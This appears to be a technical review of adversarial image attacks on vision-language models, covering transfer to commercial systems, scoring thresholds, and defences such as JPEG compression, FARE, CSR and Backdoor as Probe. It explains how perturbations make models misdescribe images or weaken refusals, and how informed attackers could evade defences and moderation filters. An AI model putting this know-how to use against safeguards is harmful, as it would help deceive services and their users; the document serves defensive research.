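The proof concerns an attacker who copies the same vector r into another network. An attacker who knew Q could add Q⁻¹r to the second network and do all the original harm. A pixel attack doesn't require knowing Q, because a change to the image that shifts the first network's internal vector by r also shifts the second network's by Q⁻¹r.

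As with the vectors in the proof, one could multiply all the values in an attention head by an invertible matrix and the next weight matrix by its inverse without changing the encoder's outputs. Two encoders may therefore store the same content in unrelated coordinates, so pasting altered values from one into the other would usually fail. But V-Attack and VEV-UAP alter the image, and each victim model computes its own values from it, so the proof gives no reason to expect these attacks to fail.

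Transfer is not guaranteed to succeed, because perfect transfer follows from assuming that the two networks compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. In practice, transfer depends on how similarly the two encoders respond to the altered image. If both VLMs use the same frozen encoder, the perturbation changes the encoder's features in exactly the same way in both.

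*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* uses 1,000 images to measure how well perturbations transfer between public encoders. Perturbations made on OpenAI's CLIP-B/32 scored 0.49 on a CLIP-B/32 trained on different data and 0.55 on CLIP-B/16, which cuts images into smaller patches. They scored 0.09 on the largest DINOv2 encoder tested, which was trained without captions. The success of CLIP-based attacks on commercial VLMs suggests that those models' encoders respond to images in ways partly similar to CLIP's.

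### Tests on real networks

Gupta and colleagues first tested their claim on image classifiers. They trained ten copies of ResNet18, a standard classifier, that differed only in their random starting point. They then searched for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another, adding it either to the pixels or to the output of one layer. The pixel perturbations worked nearly as well on other copies as on the copies used to find them. The layer perturbations mostly failed on other copies, even when the search used seven networks at once. The first layer was a partial exception, possibly because the copies' vectors had not yet diverged much there.

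The limits on the change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If colour values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about four times the usual 16/255, so the experiment supports the contrast between pixels and layers but provides little evidence about invisible perturbations.

To attack language models, Gupta and colleagues placed 80 learned vectors before a request, in positions normally used for word vectors. They optimized these vectors to make the model comply with requests it should refuse. They tested eight models in three groups, with models in the same group using vectors of the same length. Vectors learned on one model rarely had any effect on another in its group. Success on the original model also varied widely between runs, which they say limits their conclusions.

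Representation-space perturbations did transfer when the models were closely related. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 related models. Vectors learned for one model usually worked on the others, and many worked equally well. The internal vectors for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between any two of these models, compared with below 0.05 between independently developed models.

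The related models all scored above 0.99 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among a set of inputs and ignores rotations. But some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 too. Those pairs are close to the case in the proof, where two models arrange their inputs in the same pattern but in different coordinates. Cosine similarity therefore looks like a better guide than CKA to whether a copied vector will work. The related models share an origin as well as coordinates. A stricter test would separate the two by rotating one model's internal vectors, adjusting its weights to keep its outputs the same, and repeating the attack.

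Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, and say this could make representation-space attacks transfer widely. But by their own proof, a shared pattern in the representations isn't enough for these attacks to transfer unless the models also share coordinates. A shared pattern could well help pixel attacks, which don't depend on coordinates.

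### False descriptions and harmful text

Gupta and colleagues wrote their paper to explain why image attacks had failed to transfer between VLMs in two earlier studies. By their account, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would make VLMs produce harmful text, and found little or no transfer between models built like LLaVA, even when they optimized an image on eight of them together. Rando and colleagues (2024) found poor transfer between VLMs that process image and text together from the first layer. Text attacks with the same purpose can transfer. Gupta and colleagues optimized short strings of text on two VLMs at a time and tried them, without any image, on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

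Their explanation is that text is a VLM's true input, while an image acts like a change to the model's internal vectors. They compare the image to an implant in a human brain. Taken literally, this conflicts with their definitions, under which an altered image is a change to the input. Their proof implies that such an image would transfer perfectly between two VLMs that compute the same function.

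But in VLMs like LLaVA, image vectors resemble the 80 learned vectors in one important way. The language model first learned from text alone, and the vectors the projector gives it don't have to match any word. Two projectors can also produce very different vectors for the same picture.

Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors that different VLMs produced for the same 100 small photographs. After the projector, no two VLMs had similar vectors. In the last layer of the language model, the vectors were highly similar again for VLMs built on the same language model. When the researchers skipped the encoder and projector and optimized the image vectors directly, the attack transferred.

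The attack transferred at the point where the models' vectors were least alike, which seems odd. This may be because the similarity score compares the projectors' outputs, while the attack depends on how the language models process them. VLMs built on the same language model could respond alike to a vector even if their projectors would never both produce it. This would agree with the paper's conclusion that the projector blocks transfer.

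A false description is probably easier to transfer than harmful text because it relies on abilities that VLMs share. To make a VLM call a dog a cat, an attacker needs image features that resemble those of a real cat. These VLMs have all learned from pictures of cats, so each can turn such features into the word "cat" through its own projector. An image meant to elicit harmful text has to make the language model act against its training. No ordinary photograph does this, so there is no reason for different VLMs to respond to it in the same way.

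The task in the failed studies was also unusually hard, because it required a single image that would make a model comply with any harmful request. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers who reported transfer between VLMs had used visible content, sought offensive output in general, or aimed at particular answers. They say it is unclear which difference matters most. The searches in the two failed studies found no transferable image, but this does not show that none exists.

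### Success rates on closed models in 2026

The attacks that transferred to commercial VLMs in 2026 all aimed to make the VLM describe a source image as if it were an unrelated target image. They differ in how they try to keep the perturbation from depending on the surrogate models.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduced FRA-Attack, which compares patch features by their fine variation across the image and removes fine-grained noise from the gradient before each step. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduced IAU-FOA, which groups the patch features of both images and matches similar groups, while varying the altered image's brightness and colour during the search.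 *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced O-Attack, which uses many late layers of each surrogate. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops of the image in each step, while M-Attack uses one crop.

The table gives results at a budget of 16/255. In all four tests, a language model compared the VLM's description of the altered image with its description of the target image and rated their similarity from 0 to 1. The third column gives the rating an attack needed to count as a success.

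| Attack and date of paper | Image pairs | Threshold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRA-Attack, May 2026 | 1,000 | Above 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 44.5%; Claude Opus 4.6: 76.8%; Gemini 3 Flash: 50.8% |
| O-Attack, September 2026 | 1,000 | Above 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 77.2%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 81.6%; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 80.9% |
| IAU-FOA, October 2026 | 1,000 | At least 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 55.7%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4%; GPT-5.6 Terra: 59.6%; Claude Opus 5: 75.6%; Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |
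| M-Attack-V2, first posted in February 2026, with later tests | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-6 Astra: 60%; GPT-6.1 Sol: 61%; Claude Sonnet 5.5: 97% |

Jia and colleagues ran the third-row tests in August 2026. The average over those five models was 66.7 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for M-Attack-V2 under the same conditions.

Smaller perturbation budgets weaken these attacks. O-Attack's average across six models fell from 81.4 per cent at 16/255 to 47.7 per cent at 8/255. Against the GPT-6 models, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44 to 51 per cent of images at 8/255 and on at most 20 per cent at 4/255.

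SGHA-Attack produced the target caption on LLaVA in 96 per cent of cases. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that it succeeded in only 2 per cent of cases on GPT-6 Astra and 3 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol. The comparison may be unfair to the attack, because the test used the target image in place of its original reference pictures, which weren't available. Even so, success on an open model with a familiar encoder is a poor predictor of success on a closed one.

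### What the threshold changes

The 97 per cent success rate for M-Attack-V2 in the last row of the table uses a similarity threshold of only 0.3, so it doesn't show that M-Attack-V2 is the strongest attack. Suppose the descriptions of five altered images get similarity ratings of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.85. These same descriptions give a success rate of 100 per cent at a threshold of 0.3, 60 per cent at 0.5 and 20 per cent at 0.8.

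Nie and colleagues told their judge to give a rating between 0.3 and 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but differ in content, between 0.5 and 0.7 to those that have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details, and 0.7 or higher only to those that agree in core meaning. A threshold of 0.3 therefore includes answers that never mention the target's main subject, and a threshold of 0.5 still allows large gaps.

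Nie and colleagues raised the threshold in steps from 0.1 to 0.9 for O-Attack and an older method, FOA-Attack. The success rates of both fell, approaching zero on many models at the strictest settings. O-Attack stayed ahead over most of the range, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5, although its absolute success rate does.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* also reports a stricter measure for M-Attack-V2, the share of answers that matched every keyword people had assigned to the target image. This share was 20 per cent on GPT-6 Astra, 16 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 60, 61 and 97 per cent on the similarity test.

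Ignoring thresholds can even reverse a conclusion about which model is easier to fool. M-Attack succeeded on 40 per cent of images against GPT-6 Astra at a threshold of 0.3, and on 22 to 29 per cent against GPT-5.4 at 0.5. The difference may come entirely from the scoring, so these figures don't show that the newer model is easier to fool.

A common threshold removes only part of the problem. Three of the papers tested M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on two of the same models, with a threshold of 0.5 and a budget of 16/255:

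| Attack and victim model | Yuan and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 21.9% | 29.1% |
| M-Attack-V2, GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 38.3% | 46.5% |
| M-Attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| M-Attack-V2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.9% | 63.0% | 76.4% |

The two papers' results for M-Attack on Claude agree almost exactly, but their results for M-Attack-V2 differ by up to 13.5 points. Yuan and colleagues switched off the part of M-Attack-V2 that retrieves extra pictures similar to the target, while Jia and colleagues used a different set of surrogates for it. A ten-point gap between two new attacks in different papers could therefore come entirely from differences in how they were tested.

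The choice of images can matter as much. Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA twice on the same six commercial models. It averaged 75.0 per cent on 1,000 image pairs and 85.5 per cent on 100. M-Attack-V2 also scored ten points higher on the smaller set, so those 100 pairs were probably easier. The main results for M-Attack-V2 on the GPT-6 models also come from 100 pairs.

### The case against relying on the last layer

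Nie and colleagues argue that most earlier attacks transfer poorly because they measure success only at the surrogate's last layer. A perturbation optimized against a single layer can overfit the surrogate by exploiting peculiarities of that layer that other models don't share.

As their first evidence, Nie and colleagues used CKA to compare late layers on 1,000 captioned photographs. Some pairs of late layers before the last matched between image and text at least as well as the last layers did. The best match between a surrogate's encoder and a victim's encoder was also not always in the last layers. This shows that other layers contain useful information, but the researchers acknowledge that CKA alone can't establish that an attack will transfer.

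O-Attack therefore compares images and captions at several late layers, including the last 15 blocks of the largest surrogate. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates during the search, so that the perturbation can't depend on any one of them, and penalizes perturbations that work well on some surrogates or crops and badly on others. Testing versions with fewer of these parts separates their effects. The averages are over six models:

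| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39.7% |
| O-Attack with only the consistency penalty | 59.8% |
| Adding the text encoders | 60.7% |
| Adding the late image layers | 71.2% |
| Adding the random switching-off (full O-Attack) | 81.4% |

The late image layers add 10.5 points, which supports the criticism of relying on the last layer. But O-Attack was already 20 points ahead of M-Attack without them, so the last layer can't be the only cause of poor transfer. The 10.5-point gain is also less certain because the test sets seem to differ in size. The full version was tested on 1,000 images, while the three partial versions have whole-number percentages on every model, which suggests they were tested on 100.

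Other groups improved transfer by addressing different problems. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* traces M-Attack's weakness to its random crops. Even when the crops overlap heavily, their gradients are almost unrelated from one step to the next. M-Attack-V2 reduces this noise while still using the last layer. Jia and colleagues found that varying brightness and colour made the largest difference. Without it, IAU-FOA's average on their 100 pairs fell from 85.5 to 67.5 per cent.

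The criticism applies to V-Attack's main version, which uses the values of only the last attention layer, and it comes from a paper with the same first author. V-Attack's own results are consistent with the criticism, since its scores rose when it targeted the last four layers. The criticism applies less to VEV-UAP, which targets middle layers. O-Attack uses the class token after each late block instead of value features, so its results can't show whether values from many layers would transfer better than other features from the same layers.

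None of the four 2026 papers includes a value-feature attack in its main comparison, although Nie and colleagues discuss V-Attack as related work. The newest models in the V-Attack results described earlier are GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and other commercial models from 2025. M-Attack's results on newer models don't show how well V-Attack would work on them, because the 2026 tests replace whole scenes, and V-Attack's lead over M-Attack on single objects didn't hold for whole-scene replacement in aerial images.

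## What defences and safeguards withstand

A service that runs a VLM can process each image before encoding it, or use an encoder trained to resist perturbations. It can also check the VLM's answers and train the language model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have tested a few of these measures against V-Attack and VEV-UAP. Much of the other evidence comes from tests of CLIP on image classification, usually with perturbations far smaller than the 16/255 common in attacks on VLMs.

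### Blur, compression and dropout

Nie and colleagues applied three simple operations to V-Attack's images before feeding them to LLaVA-1.5. Blur averages neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression splits the image into small blocks, expresses each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Random dropout at a rate of 0.1 presumably sets a tenth of the values to zero. The table uses the V-Attack scoring rule, so a lower score means the defence worked better.

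| Processing | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.504 | 0.453 |
| Blur | 0.417 | 0.379 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.517 | 0.446 |
| Dropout | 0.454 | 0.382 |

Without processing, captions that named only the new object were about as common as captions that named only the old one. After blur, captions that named only the old object were more common by 17 percentage points, but many answers were still wrong. The small rise after JPEG compression is well within sampling error. Nie and colleagues give no scores for clean images put through the same operations, so it is unknown how much these defences would worsen results for ordinary users.

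Kim and colleagues tested VEV-UAP after JPEG compression at quality 90, which discards less detail than quality 75. The table shows how often the answer about the main object changed and how often the closest match to the answer was the correct ImageNet label.

| Victim model | Changed answers, no JPEG | Changed answers, JPEG | Correct label, clean image | Correct label, attacked | Correct label, attacked and JPEG |
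|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.1% | 49.3% | 22.0% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA | 97.5% | 63.5% | 26.0% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 94.1% | 71.3% | 26.0% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 89.9% | 80.2% | 21.6% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 96.4% | 88.5% | 32.0% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

JPEG compression restored about 60 per cent of the accuracy lost to the attack on LLaVA-1.5, but only about 10 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL. This may be because the perturbations differ between encoders and coarser patterns survive compression better, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their baseline for clean images is the same to the last digit with and without JPEG, so they seem to have reused the uncompressed results. Compression itself may therefore have changed some of the answers.

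Mild compression halved VEV-UAP's success on LLaVA-1.5, while stronger compression had no effect on V-Attack, but the tests differ in too many ways to say which attack is harder to remove. V-Attack makes a new perturbation for each image, and it crops and enlarges the image in every round of the search, so its perturbations already have to survive some resampling. Kim and colleagues describe no such step for VEV-UAP's universal pattern. They also tested a version of LLaVA-1.5 with a larger language model, used different photographs and defined success differently. Running both attacks on the same model and images, at both quality settings, would give a proper comparison.

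### When the attacker knows about the defence

Neither attack's search included the processing. If a service applies an operation D to every upload, the model receives D(x + δ), so an informed attacker would maximize J(D(x + δ)) instead of J(x + δ).

Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations, which score 10 and 7 without a defence. Blur reduces these scores to 2 and 6. An attacker who doesn't know about the blur picks the first perturbation, and the defender measures a fall from 10 to 2. An attacker who knows about it picks the second and still gets 6. Testing a defence on perturbations chosen without knowledge of it shows that it weakens those perturbations, but other permitted ones may still work.

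Dobre and colleagues say that researchers usually evaluate a defence with attacks that account for it. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes a different convention, often used in research on defending CLIP while it is in use, in which the tester attacks the original CLIP and then gives the altered images to the defended version. The paper calls this realistic because attackers can download the public model but may not know what defence a service has added. That is true of some attackers, but the measured protection then depends on the service keeping its defence secret, and the workings of a popular open-source defence are public.

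### Training the encoder to resist

Adversarial training changes the model's weights so that perturbations have less effect. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced a version for vision encoders called FARE, whose objective has this form:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ of ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ]

Here f is the original encoder, f_θ is the one in training, and δ is the perturbation, which must stay within the budget. In each round, the inner search finds a δ that moves f_θ's output far from f's output for the clean image, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. Because the new encoder's output stays close to the original's, the new encoder can replace the CLIP encoder in a finished VLM without retraining the language model.

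This objective has no term for value features, so training penalizes changes to them only to the extent that they affect the encoder's output. A disturbance that later layers cancel out isn't penalized. This indirect protection may be enough against VEV-UAP, which works only if the disturbance reaches the language model. *Robust CLIP* acknowledges that its defence protects only the visual input and that it didn't examine effects on instruction following or perception tasks.

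Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, measured this drop on 16 image collections by having CLIP choose the category name closest to each image. FARE lowered average accuracy on clean images from 63.6 to 50.1 per cent, but raised accuracy under an attack with a budget of 1/255 from 1.0 to 48.9 per cent. TeCoA, an earlier method that trains with category names, reached 43.6 per cent on clean images and 42.3 per cent under attack. Several methods from 2025 add terms to the training objective to limit the drop in clean accuracy.

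The accuracy figures for clean images are easier to trust than those for attacked images, because two tests of FARE under attack gave very different results. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) tested FARE on 13 image collections with an attack budget of 4/255, and FARE's accuracy under attack was only 4.1 per cent. On the five collections of general objects, it averaged about 9 per cent. Nie and colleagues tested FARE on those five collections and ImageNet, using the same budget and what they describe as a stronger attack, and its accuracy fell only from 66.6 to 65.4 per cent.

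The two groups used slightly different CLIP encoders, and possibly versions of FARE trained for different perturbation budgets, but these differences probably don't explain such a large gap. A likely explanation is that Nie and colleagues computed the perturbations on the original CLIP and then showed the images to the retrained encoder. In their results, TeCoA's accuracy on pictures of aircraft rises from 5.2 to 7.9 per cent under attack, which would be unlikely if the attack were aimed at TeCoA itself. If they did use the original CLIP, the 48.9 per cent for FARE measures its resistance to attacks made for a different encoder.

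Newer work still uses FARE and TeCoA as baselines. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) compares them with A-TPT, a method that adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image without retraining the encoder. On eight datasets of closely related categories, such as pet breeds, FARE and A-TPT both reached 40.3 per cent accuracy under attack. On clean images, A-TPT reached 58.6 per cent and FARE 42.2 per cent. But A-TPT only improves how CLIP matches images to category names. LLaVA doesn't do this matching, so A-TPT couldn't protect it in this form.

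### Cleaning the image before the model reads it

Diffusion purification is meant to remove a perturbation rather than make the encoder tolerate it. A defender adds enough random noise to the image to hide the perturbation, then removes the noise with an image-generating model. The encoder computes its value features from the cleaned pixels, so the defender doesn't need to know which layer the attacker chose. But noise strong enough to hide a perturbation of 16/255 also hides fine detail, and the detail the model fills in may not match the original.

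Su and Balogh write that purifying the input often reduces accuracy on clean images and remains vulnerable to attackers who know about the defence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, add that purifying with diffusion models takes a lot of computing. CLIPure cleans CLIP's final embedding instead of the pixels. Su and Balogh's method, ATAC, also corrects the final embedding, by comparing it with the embeddings of flipped and rotated copies of the image. Neither correction would reach LLaVA-1.5's language model, which receives patch features from an earlier block of CLIP.

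Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR) can protect a VLM because it corrects the pixels. It relies on the observation that perturbations work mainly through fine patterns. Nie and colleagues found that about 90 per cent or more of the gradient's energy lay in medium and fine patterns in all four CLIP encoders they measured. Smoothing also changed CLIP's embeddings of attacked photographs much more than its embeddings of ordinary ones, which changed little.

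CSR therefore makes a smoothed copy x_low of every image x and compares the two embeddings. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, the image passes through unchanged. Otherwise, CSR searches for a small correction ρ that maximizes

cos(f(x + ρ), f(x_low)) − cos(f(x + ρ), f(x)).

The first term pulls the image towards the content of its smoothed copy, and the second pushes it away from the suspicious embedding. Giving the model the smoothed copy itself would lose detail that the model needs. The correction takes three steps and changes no colour value by more than 4/255. That is too small to erase a perturbation of 16/255 pixel by pixel, but it can move the encoder's features back towards the right content.

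Nie and colleagues tested CSR on LLaVA with 300 photographs altered by V-Attack at 16/255. The attack used LLaVA's own encoder as its surrogate, which makes this a demanding test. The table also includes TTC, an earlier defence that pushes the image away from its current embedding without guiding it towards a target.

| Defence on LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
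|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 21.3% | 100.0% | 22.6% |
| TTC | 87.4% | 24.1% | 87.7% | 27.3% |
| CSR | 99.2% | 64.3% | 98.7% | 65.6% |

CSR has the best published result against V-Attack among the defences discussed here, and it barely reduces performance on clean images. However, about a third of the answers to attacked images were still wrong. Four of V-Attack's five authors also worked on CSR, so an independent test would be useful. CSR also raised Qwen2.5-VL's caption accuracy under M-Attack from 18 to 57 per cent.

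The attacks in these tests didn't try to avoid CSR. An attacker who knew about CSR would look for coarse perturbations, which remain in the smoothed copy and corrupt the guide that CSR relies on. Nie and colleagues found that coarse perturbations needed a budget of about 16/255 to do the damage that fine ones did at 2/255, and that they left visible wavy marks. They call this budget prohibitive, but it is the usual one for attacks on VLMs, including V-Attack, so it may not deter an attacker who can accept visible marks.

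CSR gave CLIP little protection against an attack that shifts the colours of the whole image. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet under this attack was 2.2 per cent without a defence and 3.7 per cent with CSR. On images with a small adversarial patch in one corner, accuracy with CSR was 57.3 per cent, close to the 62.5 per cent it reached on clean images.

### Why some defended models do better under attack

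Several test-time defences have higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. The clearest case is ATAC, which averages about 60 per cent accuracy on clean images and 81 per cent on attacked ones. On Country211, where the task is to guess which country a photograph was taken in, its accuracy rises from 16 to 66 per cent. A defence that only removed the perturbation would at best restore accuracy to its level on clean images.

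The extra accuracy must come from the attack. To make CLIP misclassify a photograph from Peru, the attacker uses the correct label to push the embedding away from "Peru". A defence that detects and reverses this push moves the embedding towards "Peru", even if CLIP couldn't have recognized the country in the clean photograph. Su and Balogh describe this as a flaw in untargeted attacks that their method, ATAC, exploits, and report that ATAC still does well when they limit or remove the flaw. Nie and colleagues see the same effect in CSR and suggest that attacked images contain clues about the correct category.

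Real attackers don't have to leave such clues. When Nie and colleagues attacked ImageNet images at 4/255 by pushing them away from the correct category name, CSR kept 60.3 per cent accuracy and FARE 46.2 per cent. When the attack instead pulled the images towards a chosen wrong category, CSR's lead almost disappeared, with 46.9 per cent against FARE's 46.7. V-Attack does both, pushing values away from "dog" while pulling them towards "cat". Some of CSR's success against V-Attack may therefore depend on the push away from "dog", and testing a version that only pulls towards the target would show how much.

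The following table gives average results on the 16 collections at 1/255. R-TPT, like A-TPT, adjusts text prompts.

| Test-time defence | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% |
| Backdoor as Probe | 61.1% | 52.3% |
| CSR | 62.9% | 58.1% |

A perturbation budget of 1/255 is also a weak test for a defence that has to protect a VLM. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tested defences at budgets from 1/255 to 32/255 and found that existing ones became much less effective as the attacks grew stronger. It attributes this to corrections of fixed strength, since a defender doesn't know how large the perturbation is, or whether there is one. Its own method estimates the correction strength from each image.

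### A detector inside the encoder

Backdoor as Probe (BaP) is useful here because its developers also attacked it with knowledge of the defence. A backdoor is normally a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, so that a certain trigger in the input produces a certain output. BaP uses the same mechanism to detect attacks. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP's internal vectors for clean and attacked images and found a direction t in which attacked images differ from clean ones, while clean images hardly vary along it. They then changed one weight matrix W in the encoder to

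W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖².

A vector equal to t now produces an extra output y, which acts as an alarm. Clean images have almost no component in the direction t, so their outputs barely change. If y exceeds a threshold, BaP searches for a small correction to the pixels.

BaP's edit works best in layer 6 of a 12-layer encoder and considerably worse in earlier or later layers. This resembles the finding that VEV-UAP does the most damage through the middle layers, although BaP edits the feed-forward network, which has no value features.

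Under an ordinary attack at 1/255, BaP's accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6 per cent. It fell to 27.2 per cent when Wang and colleagues changed the attack's objective to include keeping the alarm signal low as well as causing a wrong answer. When they gave the alarm signal ten times as much weight, accuracy rose to 34.7 per cent because the objective put too much weight on avoiding detection. They did not design the attack to counter BaP's correction step, so an attack that did could reduce accuracy below 27.2 per cent.

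BaP worked well on CLIP's category test but gave almost no protection to LLaVA, a VLM that uses a CLIP encoder. On 100 photographs altered by M-Attack at 16/255, it raised LLaVA's caption score from 21.1 to 24.6, on a scale where clean images score 100. Against FOA-Attack, it raised the score from 19.1 to 23.6.

### Reinforcing the middle-layer values

Kim and colleagues suggest that robust VLMs may need explicit protection for the values in the encoder's middle layers. They infer this from their attack but don't test it. None of the defences above provides this protection. FARE trains on the encoder's output, BaP edits a feed-forward layer, and CSR corrects pixels. *T-VSS* (2026) comes somewhat closer because it directly corrects an attacked image's internal representations, but it does so only at test time and doesn't use training to make the values robust.

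A direct test could add a term to FARE's objective that penalizes changes to the values in chosen layers:

Σ over layers ‖V_l,θ(x + δ) − V_l(x)‖²

V_l stands for the original encoder's values and V_l,θ for those of the encoder in training. Without the comparison with the original values, an encoder could satisfy the term by producing the same values for every image, which would be stable but useless.

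Protecting the values alone may not be enough. On each model that Kim and colleagues compared, at least one other middle-layer component was almost as good a target, so an attacker could switch to it if the values were reinforced. A test of this defence would therefore have to repeat the whole comparison of components on the retrained encoder, instead of only rerunning VEV-UAP.

### Image moderation filters

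Many services check uploads with a separate model that looks for banned content. V-Attack and VEV-UAP measure false answers, so their success rates don't show how often such a filter would fail. But a filter may depend on the same kind of encoder that these attacks target. A simple filter could compare an image's CLIP embedding with descriptions of banned content, which is the same calculation CLIP uses to choose a category.

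The category tests therefore give some indication of the risk. Attackers with access to the encoder reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9 per cent to zero with a perturbation budget of 1/255. A similar perturbation could make a filter of this kind miss a banned image or block a harmless one. A filter with an unknown encoder would be harder to fool, because the attacker would have to rely on transfer. The category results can't give a filter's error rate, because a filter usually makes a yes-or-no decision with a threshold its operator can adjust. To measure that rate, testers would have to run the filter on the same images with and without perturbations, and count both the banned images it missed and the harmless ones it blocked.

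A service could instead look for signs of tampering. CSR compares an image with its smoothed copy, and at 1/255 this separates clean from attacked images with an area under the curve above 0.95 on all 15 collections tested. But even a good detector would raise many false alarms if attacks are rare. If one upload in 10,000 was an attack, a detector that caught 95 per cent of attacked images and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean ones would raise about 500 false alarms for each attack it caught. False alarms do little harm in CSR, which only applies a small correction to flagged images, but they would make it impractical for a service to block flagged images.

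A model that notices something unusual about an image can still answer incorrectly. Nie and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o misdescribed an attacked image but said it suspected the image was AI-generated. This happened when the noise was obvious or the image quality was poor. They report examples but no rate, so it is unclear how often users would get such a warning.

### Trained refusals

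Developers train VLMs to refuse harmful requests, and this training mostly affects how the language model responds to its input. Altered images can weaken refusals in some open-weight models, but such images have transferred poorly between models. V-Attack and VEV-UAP tested whether the VLM describes an ordinary photograph correctly, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

A false description could still affect a refusal indirectly. If only the picture shows what makes a request harmful, the language model can take that into account only if the encoder represents it correctly. A VLM could also refuse a harmless request because it has misread the picture. Tests of V-Attack used everyday objects and harmless substitutes, so their success rates do not estimate how often a refusal would fail.

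### A second model as a checker

A service can ask another VLM to describe the same image and compare the answers. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose an attack fools each model on 40 per cent of images. It would fool both on 16 per cent if the failures were independent, but on 40 per cent if the models used the same encoder and failed on the same images.

The results for VEV-UAP suggest that models with the same encoder tend to fail together. One pattern made for the EVA-CLIP encoder changed most answers from both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, although they have different language models. The wrong answers may still differ because the attack has no target, so comparing them could reveal a problem. A targeted attack is harder to catch this way. Nie and colleagues show one V-Attack image that several VLMs from different developers all described as a cat, so comparing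 their answers would have seemed to confirm the false one.

A checker with an unusual encoder helps mainly against a careless attacker. DeepSeek-VL, for example, resisted V-Attack fairly well when the attack used one surrogate model, but not when it used three.

A checker that reads only the text of the answer has much less information. It could easily catch the repeated phrases that VEV-UAP makes LLaVA-1.5 produce, but it couldn't detect the error in "a cat on a lawn" when the photograph shows a dog, because the description is reasonable on its own.

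### Longer reasoning

Reasoning did not consistently protect commercial systems in the V-Attack tests. The attack scored much lower on o3's answers to questions than on its captions, perhaps because specific questions directed o3 to details that the attack had left intact. But against the two reasoning versions of Gemini, the attack scored about the same on both tasks.

Cropping or enlarging part of the image could help more than reasoning for longer about the same image vectors, because the encoder computes new vectors for that part and a perturbation may not survive the change. V-Attack's search already includes crops that keep at least 75 per cent of the image, so smaller crops would be a more informative test.

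### Removing suspect content from the context

A service that detects a suspicious image during a conversation can remove the image and continue. Dobre and colleagues found that some specially optimized images still affect the model after removal unless the system also rebuilds its cached keys and values. Rebuilding takes extra time and memory and can lower accuracy on long reasoning tasks.

Rebuilding the cache does not remove the text of the conversation. If V-Attack has already made the VLM write that the photograph shows a cat, that sentence stays in the model's context after the image is gone, and the model can no longer check it against the photograph. The service would also have to remove the earlier answers that depended on the image, or have the model regenerate them from a clean copy of the image.
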